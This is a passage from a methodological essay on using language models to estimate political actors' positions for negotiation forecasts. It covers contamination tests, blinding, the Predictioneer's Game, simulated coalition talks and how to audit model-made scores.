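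No published study seems to have tested directly whether a model's own position predicts its errors in placing political actors. Researchers could ask dozens of models for their views on an issue, have the same models place parties on it, and estimate

B = a + bP + ε

where B is a model's average offset from the experts, P is the model's own position on the same scale, and ε is error. A positive b would mean that models pull other actors toward their own views, and a negative b that they push them away, as the human experts did.

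On Barmettler's questionnaire, the 66 models differed less from one another on the left-right dimension than members of the same party did in four of the six Swiss parties. If nearly all models lean the same way, comparing them reveals little about how that leaning affects their scores. Researchers could learn more by instructing one model to adopt left-wing views and then right-wing views, and having it score the same actors each time. If the scores changed, that would suggest the model's politics can affect its judgment, though an assigned role may work differently from a leaning acquired in training.

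## Testing whether the model is repeating its training data

A model can agree closely with an expert survey because its training data included the survey's results. Anyone can download the Chapel Hill scores, and Benoit and colleagues report that by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 1,328 citations of the 1999–2010 data file alone. This kind of leakage is one of three, and each causes problems in different uses.

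### What leakage spoils

If a model has memorized an expert survey's published scores for every German party on European integration, an analyst who asks for one of those scores will get a good answer. But the model's agreement with the survey is then not evidence that it can judge positions. Researchers can't infer from it how well the model would score an actor that no survey covers, such as a forest owners' association.

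A model can also recognize an actor and score it by reputation. This is mostly what the analyst wants in recall-based scoring, since experts also rely on what they know of the actor, but it is an error in text-based scoring. If a party known for opposing immigration publishes a moderate manifesto, the model may still give it the old score. Experts may also be slow to notice the change, and the error then makes the model look more accurate because its score matches theirs.

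Models that simulate members of the public can also reflect their training data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.y.s.s and colleagues, 2025) compared models' political leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those of their training data and with public opinion in surveys. The models' leanings closely followed the training data and did not correlate strongly with public opinion. A simulated sample may therefore reflect the views of people who write about an issue more than the views of people who would answer a poll about it.

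The remaining kind is hindsight, when a model knows how an event turned out. Hindsight can't affect estimates for a pending bill, but it can invalidate a test of a forecasting method on past bills. A model that knows a subsidy survived may give the subsidy's defenders more influence than they appeared to have before the vote.

### Benchmarks newer than the model

The simplest protection against a memorized benchmark is to use one published after the model's training cutoff. Weidmann and colleagues did this with V-Dem's scores for 2023 and concluded that it ruled out contamination. It does rule out copying those particular scores, but V-Dem had already published scores for 2022 on the same questions. Most countries' institutions change little in a year, so a model that had memorized the 2022 scores could do well on the 2023 ones.

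GPT-4o probably didn't copy many of the 2022 scores, because they would have correlated with the new scores far more strongly than its own estimates did (0.64 on average). It could still have remembered some. Denney and DiGiuseppe found weaker results on recently changed scores, which could reflect partial copying or reliance on reputations that lag behind events. Researchers could learn more by reporting how well the previous edition predicts the new one and whether the model predicts the changes between them.

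*Survey Response Generation* (2025) had models predict people's votes in the 2016 American and 2017 German election studies. Both datasets might have leaked into training, so the paper also used the 2025 German study, with 6,771 respondents. Its fieldwork began after the release of the Llama 3 models and of OLMo's training data, so those models are unlikely to have seen the answers. They could still have learned how similar people voted in earlier elections, which is legitimate knowledge for a prediction but makes the new survey a less independent test.

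*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests how well language models infer American voters' ethnicity from their names, which a model could do by reproducing information from public voter files. Accuracy was about the same for people who first registered after the training cutoff as for those who registered before it, and it also held for invented names that appear in no voter file.

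The same comparison would be harder to interpret for political actors. A new voter usually shares a name with many other people, while a new party's name may reveal almost nothing. If a model did worse on new parties, the reason could be that it had memorized the old parties' scores, or that its training data contained less information about the new ones.

A model may also have access to text written after its stated cutoff. The cutoff usually describes the main body of training text, and developers may use newer material when they train the model to follow instructions. Chat versions can search the web while they answer. A company can update a model without renaming it, so researchers should record the exact version or use one with downloadable parameters.

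Training a model only on synthetic data does not solve the problem either. The head of TypeSafe says the company trained JEV this way, but Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that text written by another model reflects what that model learned, so JEV could still have learned the benchmarks indirectly. They suggest testing JEV on a benchmark built after the model's release.

### Asking for the scores directly

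Researchers can also ask a model to reproduce the benchmark. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, did this for four well-known questionnaires on personality and values. They gave 21 models a questionnaire's name and a question number and asked for the question's wording. They also had the models fill in a missing keyword, name the trait a question measures, apply the scoring rules, and choose answers that would produce a given score.

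| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Without memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the reconstructed question to the real one | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Share of missing keywords filled in | 0.39 | 0.79 | Unknown |
| Accuracy in naming the trait (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Average error in applying the scoring rules | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
| Average error in reaching a target score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 |

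Such tests need a baseline, which the last column provides. For wording, the baseline is the similarity between a question and a short definition of its trait. The average model's score of 0.31 was no higher than this baseline, so it isn't evidence of memorization, but GPT-5's 0.56 probably is.

The other baselines assume random guessing on a five-point scale or among five traits. These baselines are too easy to beat, because a model can work out that a question about being talkative measures extraversion without having seen the question. The last three rows may therefore reflect understanding as much as memory, and the missing keywords are better evidence of memorization.

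A model that can't recite a dataset may still be repeating what it learned about it in training. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked 37 models for the published Lithuanian wording of survey questions, and 22 of them never came close. Yet one model's reasoning, in English, showed familiarity with the family of questionnaires the questions came from. Similarly, a model might be unable to recite a party's Chapel Hill score even though its training data included several articles reporting that the experts consider the party strongly Eurosceptic.

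No published study seems to have asked models directly for Chapel Hill or V-Dem scores. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a test that others could adapt. The researchers gave an AI agent a published study's reference and main claim, but not its data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure.

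A test based on an expert survey would ask the model for each party's published mean to two decimal places. If the model's errors are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 4 percent of its answers will fall within 0.05 of the published mean by luck, or 8 parties out of 200. If 60 did, the model would almost certainly be reproducing memorised scores.

### Removing the names

Blinding mainly tests whether the model is scoring a party by its reputation. Benoit and colleagues replaced the party names and abbreviations in GPT-4o's summaries with a neutral marker, then had the model score them again. The new scores correlated with the originals at 0.99. The researchers call this "compelling evidence that leakage is not present", but the test covers only the scoring step, because GPT-4o wrote the summaries before the names were removed.

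Many of the summaries never contained a party name. The researchers had something to remove in 1,412 of 2,892 summaries, but the correlation includes 2,298 pairs of scores, so at least 886 pairs compare a summary with an identical copy of itself. Even if those identical copies received identical scores, the correlation among the altered summaries would still be about 0.98. On the European Union, where the overall correlation was lowest at 0.95, it would be roughly 0.92.

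A bigger problem is that the summaries still contained other clues to the party's identity. Benoit and colleagues give an example that begins with "Austria's FPÖ party (2006)". The procedure they describe would remove "FPÖ" but leave the country and year, and a model could easily identify the party from the policies that follow.

The finance paper *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested how often models could identify a company from news that omitted its name. Commercial models picked the right company from four candidates 62 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a guess that ignored the news. A party with an unusual mix of policies may be just as easy to recognize.

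The models that wrote the summaries had also seen the parties' names. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the manifesto's overall ideology, and the party's name could have influenced that inference. Suppose a far-right party's manifesto doesn't mention decentralization, but GPT-4o recognizes the party and adds to the summary that it probably favours a strong central state. Removing the name from the summary leaves that sentence in place, so the score stays the same. The 0.99 therefore shows that the names hardly affected the scoring of finished summaries, but they could still have affected the content of those summaries.

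A stricter test would remove the names from the manifesto before the model summarizes it, then check whether a model can still identify the party. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) uses a similar procedure for company texts. A model masks identifying details, including places, industries, dates and every number, and another step tests whether the company is still recognizable. If it is, the model paraphrases the text and the test runs again.

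Masking identifying details would remove much of a manifesto's content. Nobody can score a Scottish nationalist party on independence after replacing Scotland with a placeholder, or judge a tax policy without the tax rates. It might be better to accept that models will recognize some parties, and compare their accuracy on those parties with their accuracy on the rest. This comparison would be imperfect because the unrecognized parties would probably also have vaguer manifestos.

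Another option is to limit the facts a model learns in training, instead of hiding information in the document. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text from which software had removed most names, so that they would learn language but few facts about particular people and organisations. The software missed 10 to 13 percent of the names, and a description can still identify someone without a name. Such a model could estimate a party's position from its manifesto with little information about the party's reputation, but it might miss references that an informed reader would understand.

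Corti and Siraj headed each batch of sentences with the party's acronym and its identifier in the Chapel Hill survey, their benchmark. The models rated the parties as greener on average than the experts did, so the models were not simply copying the published scores. But the labels could still have helped them rank the parties correctly. Corti and Siraj plan a blinded run that hides the parties' identities.

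### Could the models have known the expert scores?

Benoit and colleagues also argue that the models did not have access to the expert survey data. They support this by quoting Gemini's reply that it would not be recalling Chapel Hill scores. But in the same conversations, from May 2025, Gemini called it "highly probable" that its training included published analyses of the survey. Claude could not say whether it had learned specific scores, and ChatGPT said it could not guarantee that it would ignore what it already knew about a party.

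None of these answers is good evidence, because a model can't inspect its training data. The Gemini model in the conversation was also newer than the one the study used for scoring. Since the survey data are public, it is safer to assume the models were trained on at least some of them.

The researchers also point out that they had the models score parties on a 7-point scale, whereas the experts had used scales with 11 or 20 points. But scores are easy to convert between scales. A party at 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 converts to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and even a model that has learned only that the experts put the party well to the right will output 5 or 6.

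Changing a survey question is a better test of memorization when the original answer would be wrong for the new version. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell when the questions were reworded, most sharply in the subjects with the most signs of contamination. An analyst could reverse a scale or ask about a narrower issue than the survey did. A drop in accuracy would suggest memorization, though models also get the direction of a scale wrong for other reasons.

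Benoit and colleagues' best argument against memorization is that the models' correlation with the experts was only 0.49 on decentralization, whereas reproducing memorized scores should have given a high correlation on every issue. This is convincing evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against partial recall. A model may have memorized parties' well-known positions on Europe or immigration but very few of their positions on regional government, which would also produce high correlations on some issues and a low one on decentralization.

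*Codebook LLMs* (2024) makes a similar argument about hand-coded manifestos. The manifestos and coding instructions are online and probably in the training data, but access to the codes for individual sentences requires registration, and the models did worse on this dataset than on the others. Their low accuracy suggests they were not copying the codes, but it is also a reason to doubt how well they can code manifestos.

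The coalition agreements are a better test because nobody had published scores for them on these issues that the models could have copied. The models could still have used the governing parties' reputations, which would make it easier to place an agreement somewhere between those parties' positions. Memorized scores probably explain little of Benoit and colleagues' results, but nobody has measured how much the parties' reputations contributed.

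### Changing the name or the text

Researchers can also put a different actor's name on the same text instead of removing the name. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) had models label Austrian political statements as positive, neutral or negative, with and without party names. Adding the name of the centre-left SPÖ made a positive label 6.7 percentage points more likely. The names of the centre-right ÖVP and the far-right FPÖ made the labels more negative. In an earlier study, human coders reacted only to the names of the Greens and the FPÖ.

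An analyst can use the same idea to estimate how much weight a model gives to reputation. Assume that the model's score mixes what the text says with what the model already believes:

S = (1 − w)T + wR

Here S is the score, T is the position in the text, R is the actor's reputation, and w is the weight on reputation. If the same text goes in under two names, A and B, then T cancels out:

w = (S_A − S_B) / (R_A − R_B)

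The analyst can estimate the reputations by asking the model about each actor without giving it a document. Suppose an industry association has a reputation of 90 and a campaign group has one of 10. If the same letter scores 66 under the association's name and 50 under the group's, w is (66 − 50)/(90 − 10), or 0.2.

A small weight on the actor's name can be reasonable, because the name can help a reader interpret vague wording. A "fair carbon price" probably means something different to a steel association than to a campaign group. But the name should make almost no difference when the demand is clear, such as ending a subsidy in 2028.

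Researchers can also keep the name and change the text. If they reverse a party's promises on immigration, the score should move to the other side of the scale. Invented organisations are useful too, because they have no reputation and the researcher chooses the position in the text. Accurate scores for invented organisations show that the model can read a position from a text, but it may still rely on reputation when it recognises a real name.

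### Control questions

A control question can test whether a model is relying on the text, because the answer it should then give is known in advance. In their study of salience, Benoit and Laver asked Gemini about asteroid defence. Gemini rates this as an important issue when asked in general, but they did not expect any manifesto to mention it. Gemini gave it a score of zero in all 246 manifestos, and Benoit and Laver concluded that this type of contamination from training data was not a concern.

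The result shows that Gemini didn't read a generally important issue into documents that ignore it. But no party has a reputation for caring about asteroids, so the question couldn't test whether parties' reputations affected the scores. Gemini could pass this test and still score a green party higher on the environment than its manifesto justifies.

A harder control would use an issue for which the party is well known. A researcher could delete every passage about nuclear power from a green party's manifesto and ask for the party's position on it, in which case the correct answer would be "NA". If the model answered that the party opposes nuclear power, that would be an incorrect reading of the edited manifesto, even though the party does hold that position.

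### Hindsight

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work well. The economics paper *Large Language Models* (2024) tested this instruction on bills in the US Congress, only 7.4 percent of which passed the House. The bills' text was probably in the model's training data, and substantial leakage remained despite the instruction. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites a similar result by Sarkar and Vafa (2024), who had models assess risks from transcripts of companies' earnings calls.

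*Named Entity Swapping* proposes replacing the names in old texts so that a model cannot connect the texts to real events. It is not obvious what to replace in legislation, because a bill's provisions identify it and are also what the actors disagree about.

Testing the model on an event after its training cutoff is more reliable. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states in the 2024 US presidential election, mainly with a version of the Qwen model from April 2024. The simulation predicted the right winner in every state except Nevada. The result could not have been in that model's training data, but the researchers knew it by the time they published, so readers have to trust that it did not influence their choice of prompts and settings. Wu likewise used models from before the 2025 layoffs but chose what to measure after the layoffs had begun.

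Researchers can record the estimates before the outcome, when neither they nor the models can know the result. Sprinz and Zolotov did this for the German forest payments, collecting their estimates before formal negotiations began. A team that can study only past bills should use a model released before the decision, even if a newer one would read the documents better.

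## What errors in the estimates do to a forecast of a negotiation

The simplest way to forecast a negotiation is to average the actors' positions, giving each actor a weight equal to its influence times its salience:

forecast = Σ (influence × salience × position) / Σ (influence × salience)

Suppose a ministry, a farmers' association and an environmental group are negotiating over a farm subsidy. Each one's position is a number on a scale from 0, which means no subsidy, to 100, which means the largest subsidy anybody has proposed.

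| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 30 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Farmers' association | 80 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Environmental group | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The weighted positions add up to 60.9 and the weights to 1.31, so the forecast is 60.9 / 1.31 = 46.5. The farmers have slightly more weight than the ministry because they care much more about the subsidy.

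### Which errors matter most

The next table shows what happens to the forecast if some of these numbers are wrong.

| Error | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers' position 70 instead of 80 | 42.4 | −4.1 |
| Farmers' salience 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 39.0 | −7.5 |
| Environmental group's influence 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 40.3 | −6.2 |
| Every position 10 points too high | 56.5 | +10.0 |
| Every influence score doubled | 46.5 | 0 |

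The salience error lowers the forecast more than the error in the farmers' position does, but it is also larger, at four-tenths of the scale instead of one-tenth. If the analyst put the farmers' salience at 0.8, the forecast would fall by only 1.6 points. In practice, salience errors could still distort forecasts more than position errors, because models' estimates match experts' much less closely on salience than on positions.

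An error in a position changes the forecast in proportion to the actor's share of the total weight. The farmers have 41 percent of the weight, so a 10-point error in their position moves the forecast by 4.1 points. For an error in influence or salience, the effect also depends on how far the actor is from the forecast:

change in forecast = change in weight × (position − original forecast) / new total weight

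If an actor's position equals the forecast, its influence does not change the result. Analysts should therefore take the most care when estimating the influence and salience of actors at the extremes, such as an environmental group that a model overrates because it is often in the news.

Errors that vary randomly from actor to actor partly cancel. If each position is typically off by 10 points, the forecast for these three actors will typically be off by 6.0 points, and a forecast for twenty equally weighted actors by 2.2. But an offset that is the same for every actor shifts the forecast by its full amount, however many actors there are, and it has no effect on a model's correlation with an expert panel.

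### The Predictioneer's Game

The weighted average uses each actor's opening position and ignores the bargaining that follows. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes the Predictioneer's Game, a model that simulates this bargaining. It needs a flexibility score for each actor, in addition to position, salience and potential influence. The score runs from 0, for an actor who would accept no compromise, to 100, for one who would accept any outcome to reach a deal.

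In each round, the software pairs every actor with every other in both directions, so twenty actors play 380 two-player games. An actor can propose a compromise or demand that the other adopt its position. The other can accept, make a counter-proposal or resist, and either can try to coerce the other at some loss to itself. Neither knows whether the other prefers coercion to compromise, or whether it would fight back under pressure. Both at first treat these possibilities as equally likely, then revise their beliefs as the game goes on.

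The software then discards proposals that are not credible. A proposal is credible if the actor receiving it would give in to coercion, or if it asks that actor to move less than its flexibility allows. Each actor's new position is the average of the credible proposals it received, weighted by influence times salience. The forecast is the weighted average of all the credible proposals, smoothed over neighbouring rounds. The game ends when another round would leave the actors worse off overall.

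The game still uses weighted averages, so the errors in the table above probably affect it in broadly similar ways. But small errors can also have large effects. Suppose the positions run from 0 to 100 and someone proposes 50 to the farmers, who want 80. The farmers would have to move by 30 percent of the range, so the proposal counts if their flexibility is 31 but not if it is 29.

Bueno de Mesquita measures how uncertain a forecast is by varying the inputs at random, rerunning the game many times and reporting a range that contains 95 percent of the results. This range does not account for an error that shifts every position by the same amount.

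### How accurate the game has been

The best-known accuracy figure, 90 percent, is for an older model by Bueno de Mesquita that had no flexibility scores. In an article from the Hoover Institution, former CIA analyst Stanley Feder says the agency got this figure by testing the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known. Bueno de Mesquita himself finds the figure's meaning unclear, since most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

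The experts who supplied the inputs also got the direction right about 90 percent of the time. According to Feder, the model's advantage was precision. It was exactly right in about 60 percent of cases, roughly twice as often as the experts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock was unimpressed by the 90 percent figure, because a forecaster who always predicts a dry day in Phoenix will also usually be right. He also argued that individual experts are easy to beat, often by simple averaging. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied that the CIA's questions had included hard ones, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. In his 2009 book, he had also predicted, against the prevailing view, that the Copenhagen climate summit that year would fail.

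The objection about averaging is easier to test. Bueno de Mesquita compared several methods on past European Union decisions, using experts' estimates of member states' positions and salience. The table gives each method's average error in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | 9 issues with flexibility scores | 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on | All 162 issues in the main dataset |
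|---|---|---|---|
| Predictioneer's Game | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Weighted average | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |
| Older model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

The game did somewhat better than the weighted average on the two smaller sets and no better on the largest. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the smaller sets are fairer tests, because EU governments negotiate with one another constantly and trade favours across issues, which his model does not represent. His argument is reasonable, but nine issues is a very small sample, and he was testing his own model. A rival bargaining model by Schneider and colleagues had an average error of 19.5 points on all 162 issues.

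In a longer test, Bueno de Mesquita ran his game on data from 1980 to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year until 2008. In the 1980s, assuming no change was more accurate, with an average error of 8 percent of the scale compared with the game's 16 percent. From 2001 to 2008, the game was more accurate, with an average error of 19 percent compared with 29 percent for assuming no change. The game's inputs included nothing after 1980, but he already knew how events had turned out.

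Errors in the inputs can also make it harder to tell which negotiation model is best. Studies of EU legislation found that a simple compromise model predicted outcomes better than models built around legislative procedure. A critic suggested that measurement error might explain this. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) agreed that such error matters but argued that the critic's result depended on an unrealistic assumption.

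### Losing one input

The nine EU issues also show how much a single type of input can matter. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced every flexibility score with 50, the game's average error rose from 8.9 points to about 22, nearly twice the weighted average's error. The median error rose much less, from 7.7 to 10.1 or 16.0 depending on how he measured influence, so a few very large errors probably account for much of the increase in the average.

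Giving every actor the same score is an extreme error, and a language model's estimates might well be better than that. But flexibility is hard to find in documents, because an association that published how far it would retreat would weaken its bargaining position. Without a good source for flexibility, an analyst may be better off using the weighted average.

However, the inputs don't have to come from experts. Students in Bueno de Mesquita's seminar at New York University took theirs from internet searches, and one project identified the growing influence of the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Pakistan about seven months before the *New York Times* reported it. This is encouraging for language models that work from online documents, though a single success picked after the fact is weak evidence.

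### Updating the German forecasts

Sprinz and Krott used the Predictioneer's Game to update earlier forecasts of German forest payments after the federal election of February 2025. They dropped the Liberals, who had lost all their seats, and removed a possible EU veto. They also changed seven of the 72 inputs for the remaining 18 actors, all of them influence scores, to reflect the likely new government.

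| Payments for | Scale | Rules of 2022/2023 | Forecast with 2022 inputs | Forecast with 2025 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing carbon | 0–100 | 0 | 46.6 | 48.6 |
| Nature conservation | 0–100 | 35 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Climate resilience | 0–50 | 15 | 20.6 | 22.6 |

The influence changes were the same for all three issues, but the forecast for conservation fell by 14 points and the other two rose by 2. In a weighted average, moving influence from one actor to another changes the result only if the two have different positions. The Christian Democrats gained influence while the Greens and the environmental groups lost it, and the two sides were probably furthest apart on conservation. The published forecasts don't show how much of the fall came from the seven scores and how much from dropping the Liberals or the veto.

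Sprinz and Krott changed these inputs because politics had changed, but outdated inputs would cause an error of the same size. A language model with a training cutoff before the election might still treat the Christian Democrats as an opposition party, and an analyst who used its scores would get a conservation forecast nearer to 47 than to 33. Telling the model who is in government would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

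It is too early to say whether 33 is right. Sprinz and Krott ran the new forecasts on 11 April 2025, the day after the coalition agreement came out, but the agreement is too vague on forests to test them. Sprinz and Krott say a conclusive assessment has to wait until the end of the parliamentary term. The carbon forecast looks doubtful so far, since the rules of 2022 and 2023 provided no payment for carbon storage, and both researchers think a payment programme is unlikely in the short run.

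### Human inputs against model inputs

Sprinz and Zolotov ran the most direct comparison so far. They used the Predictioneer's Game to forecast the future of the same German payments, once with inputs from human experts and once with inputs that language models extracted from documents on the internet. The game always gives the same forecast for the same inputs, so any difference between the forecasts had to come from the inputs.

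On two of the three questions, the forecasts were almost the same. On the third, they differed by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Sprinz and Zolotov describe this as a difference of a quarter, so one of the two forecasts was probably about 40. They do not say in their public abstract which question this was or which inputs differed.

The experts and the models may have disagreed about positions on that one question, or they may have disagreed about influence on all three, since Sprinz and Krott's changes to influence came with a large shift in one forecast and small shifts in the other two. Only comparing the inputs actor by actor could show which explanation is right.

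Errors can also cancel, so the two close forecasts don't prove that the inputs were similar. In the farm example, suppose the experts supply the original numbers, while a model puts the farmers at 70 instead of 80 and the environmental group's salience at 0.4 instead of 0.9. The first error lowers the forecast and the second raises it, so the model's inputs give a forecast of 46.6, compared with 46.5 from the experts' inputs.

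The disagreement reappears when the analyst tests a hypothetical change. If an election doubled the environmental group's influence, the forecast would be 40.3 with the experts' inputs and 43.1 with the model's. The two sets also lead to different advice, because the experts' scores suggest that the group will fight hard over the subsidy, while the model's suggest that it has higher priorities.

Averaging also brings forecasts together even when the inputs have nothing in common. Suppose two people each pick positions for twenty equally weighted actors at random between 0 and 100. The averages of their numbers will be within 10 points of each other about 73 percent of the time, and within 2 points about 17 percent of the time. The Predictioneer's Game does more than average positions, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that a 10-point gap between forecasts is weak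 evidence that the inputs agree. The two very narrow gaps are better evidence that the experts and the models had some information in common.

Agreement between the two sets of forecasts doesn't show that either is accurate, because both came from the same negotiation model. Across the 162 EU issues, that model missed the outcome by 22.8 points on average, though it was run without real flexibility scores.

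### Letting models play the actors

Language models can also play the actors and negotiate in words, so nobody has to score positions or salience. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a model playing each stakeholder reads a bill and answers whether that stakeholder would benefit or be harmed. It then sees the others' answers, chooses whom to persuade or ally with, and sends them a message of up to 150 characters. After reading the messages sent to it, it answers again. These answers could show which side each stakeholder would take, but not what compromise it would accept.

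*Digital Pantheon*, a 2026 paper by Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, cites a system called the Political Actor Agent that predicted legislators' recorded votes with 91.8 percent accuracy. As with party positions, that figure should be compared with a baseline, since a guess based on party alone might do nearly as well. *PoliticalSim* (2026) simulates elections as well as legislatures. Switching off its individual mechanisms showed that party discipline and constituency interests strongly affected how simulated legislators behaved. With one of the models tested, the simulated ranking of parties by seats had a correlation above 0.6 with the real ranking in only four of seven countries.

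Coalition talks are a harder test, because the parties have to write an agreement. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced them as a task for language models. Van Mulders and colleagues simulated the talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election. They trained three versions of the language model Gemma 3, each on the manifesto of one party in the resulting coalition. The version for the largest party, the N-VA, was also instructed to mediate as a neutral broker. Over four rounds, it drafted an agreement on each of 22 policy areas.

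Another language model compared the provisions from three such simulations with the real coalition agreement and classified 10 percent as fully present, 36 percent as partly present and 54 percent as absent. The simulated provisions often included invented budgets, percentages and deadlines. Only 1 percent of the provisions on finance and budget were fully present in the real agreement.

Provisions taken directly from a party's manifesto were absent from the real agreement 47 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those the models made up during the talks. A list of the parties' manifesto promises might have matched the agreement just as well without any simulated bargaining, and it would help to know how many of those promises reached it. Gemma 3 came out in 2025, so its training data may have included the 2019 agreement.

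Simulated talks can also distort the balance of power. Van Mulders and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues tested models on drafting compromises from 2,225 European Parliament records and found a systematic bias toward the positions of dominant parties. In Van Mulders and colleagues' own early tests, a mediator without party training favoured moderate parties, even when it had figures for each party's voting power. The two biases would work in opposite directions if the largest party were also the most extreme, so no fixed correction would remove both.

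Van Mulders and colleagues dealt with this by using the N-VA version as mediator. The N-VA then had the most influence on the simulated agreement in every run, partly because of that choice. It had 40 percent of the influence, compared with half of the coalition's seats.

Errors are also harder to trace in simulated talks than in a numerical forecast. If a numerical forecast of the farm subsidy looks too low, the analyst can raise the farmers' salience and see what changes. A language model playing the farmers also behaves as if it had a certain salience and flexibility, but these aren't written down as numbers the analyst can adjust.

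Simulated talks have an advantage over the Predictioneer's Game when actors trade one issue for another, which the game handles poorly. In the Flemish simulation, 41 percent of the provisions that combined different parties' demands were absent from the real agreement, a slightly lower share than for provisions taken from a single manifesto. An analyst could therefore use simulated talks to look for possible package deals, then ask people who know the actors whether the actors would accept those deals.

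## Auditing a model-made map of actors

An audit should start with the decision that the scores will inform, because that determines how large an error matters. In the farm subsidy example, the forecast was 46.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a budget office will set money aside only if the forecast is above 40. The office would make the wrong decision only if the forecast were at least 6.5 points too high. The farmers have 41 percent of the weight, so their position alone would have to be about 16 points too high, and the ministry's about 17. The environmental group's position alone can't change the decision, since moving it from 10 to 0 lowers the forecast by only 2 points. But the decision would also be wrong if all three positions were 6.5 points too high.

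The farmers and the ministry are pivotal here, meaning an error in either one's score could change the decision. The analyst can make the same calculation for influence and salience, then spend most of the audit on the scores where an error could have that effect.

A researcher with a dataset of hundreds of actors usually asks a different kind of question, such as whether business associations want looser rules than campaign groups do. An error in one actor's score hardly matters for that comparison, but an error that affects the two groups differently does. The table lists the audit steps for each case in order.

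| Step | Map of about twenty actors | Dataset of hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and the error it can bear | Find the pivotal actors and how wrong each score could safely be | Name the average, gap or regression result, and the precision it needs |
| 2. Fix models, versions, prompts and sources | Write them down before scoring anyone | Register them publicly before scoring anyone |
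| 3. Choose actors for experts to score | All pivotal actors, plus about six others at random | A random sample, with extra obscure actors |
| 4. Collect the expert scores | Several experts for each pivotal actor | One expert per actor can be enough |
| 5. Measure the error | Examine each difference separately | Calculate the offset and spread for each type of actor |
| 6. Vary models and prompts | Rerun the forecast with each set of scores | Rerun the analysis with each set of scores |
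| 7. Publish the record | Scores, sources, prompts and expert scores | The same, plus each actor's chance of selection for the check |

### Settling the choices before scoring

Several models, prompts and settings are usually defensible for the same task, and they can give very different results. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, had nine models simulate 85 real people's answers to two psychological questionnaires. Cummins tested 252 combinations of model, settings, background information on each person and ways of presenting the questions in the prompt.

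Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination gave 0.24, but raising its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

Some of this apparent error comes from the small number of people. When Cummins repeatedly split them in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations were typically off by 0.26, so an average simulation was about as good a guide as another forty people. But a researcher who tried only one combination couldn't know whether it was average.

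Cummins also repeated the test in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 supply one missing answer from a person's other answers. In the original study, GPT-3's pattern of links between answers correlated with the human pattern at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 combinations on 500 of the respondents, and the 53 combinations that gave usable results produced correlations from 0.23 to 0.84.

Picking the combination that best fits some human data can be misleading too. With half of the 85 people, Cummins found one that matched the human correlation almost exactly (0.169 against 0.165). In the other half, it gave −0.02 when the human figure was 0.357. The same procedure worked much better with the 500 respondents, where the best combination's correlation fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. An analyst with expert scores for eight actors is in a worse position than Cummins was with 85 people, and should not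 use those scores both to choose a prompt and to report its accuracy.

The choice of model can also reverse a finding based on texts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, used nearly 2,900 tweets by US legislators that people had labelled as civil or uncivil. The human labels showed less incivility from Republicans than from Democrats. Language models labelled the same tweets under ten set-ups, and all ten showed more incivility from Republicans, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. In the worst case, the model mislabelled 48 percent of the tweets, and its errors were related to the legislator's party.

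Accurate labels can still lead to wrong statistical conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 37 labelling tasks and measured how often the choice of model and prompt led to such errors. On several tasks, the labels scored above 0.93 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, but more than half of the conclusions were wrong. Random labels did about as badly, leading to wrong conclusions 52.5 percent of the time on average.

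Before scoring any actors, the analyst should write down what the scores are for, which human scores will serve as the benchmark, and how closely the model's scores must match them. The plan should also list the alternative models and prompts to try. Cummins recommends reporting all the results, and *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends documenting every combination tested, including those the researcher abandoned.

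Comparing forecasts across models and prompts takes little work for a map of twenty actors. Three models and four wordings of the prompt give twelve sets of scores and twelve forecasts. If the forecasts run from 43 to 49, the budget office's decision doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of model and wording, but it does if they run from 33 to 51. A narrow range doesn't rule out a mistake shared by all twelve forecasts.

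### Choosing which actors to check

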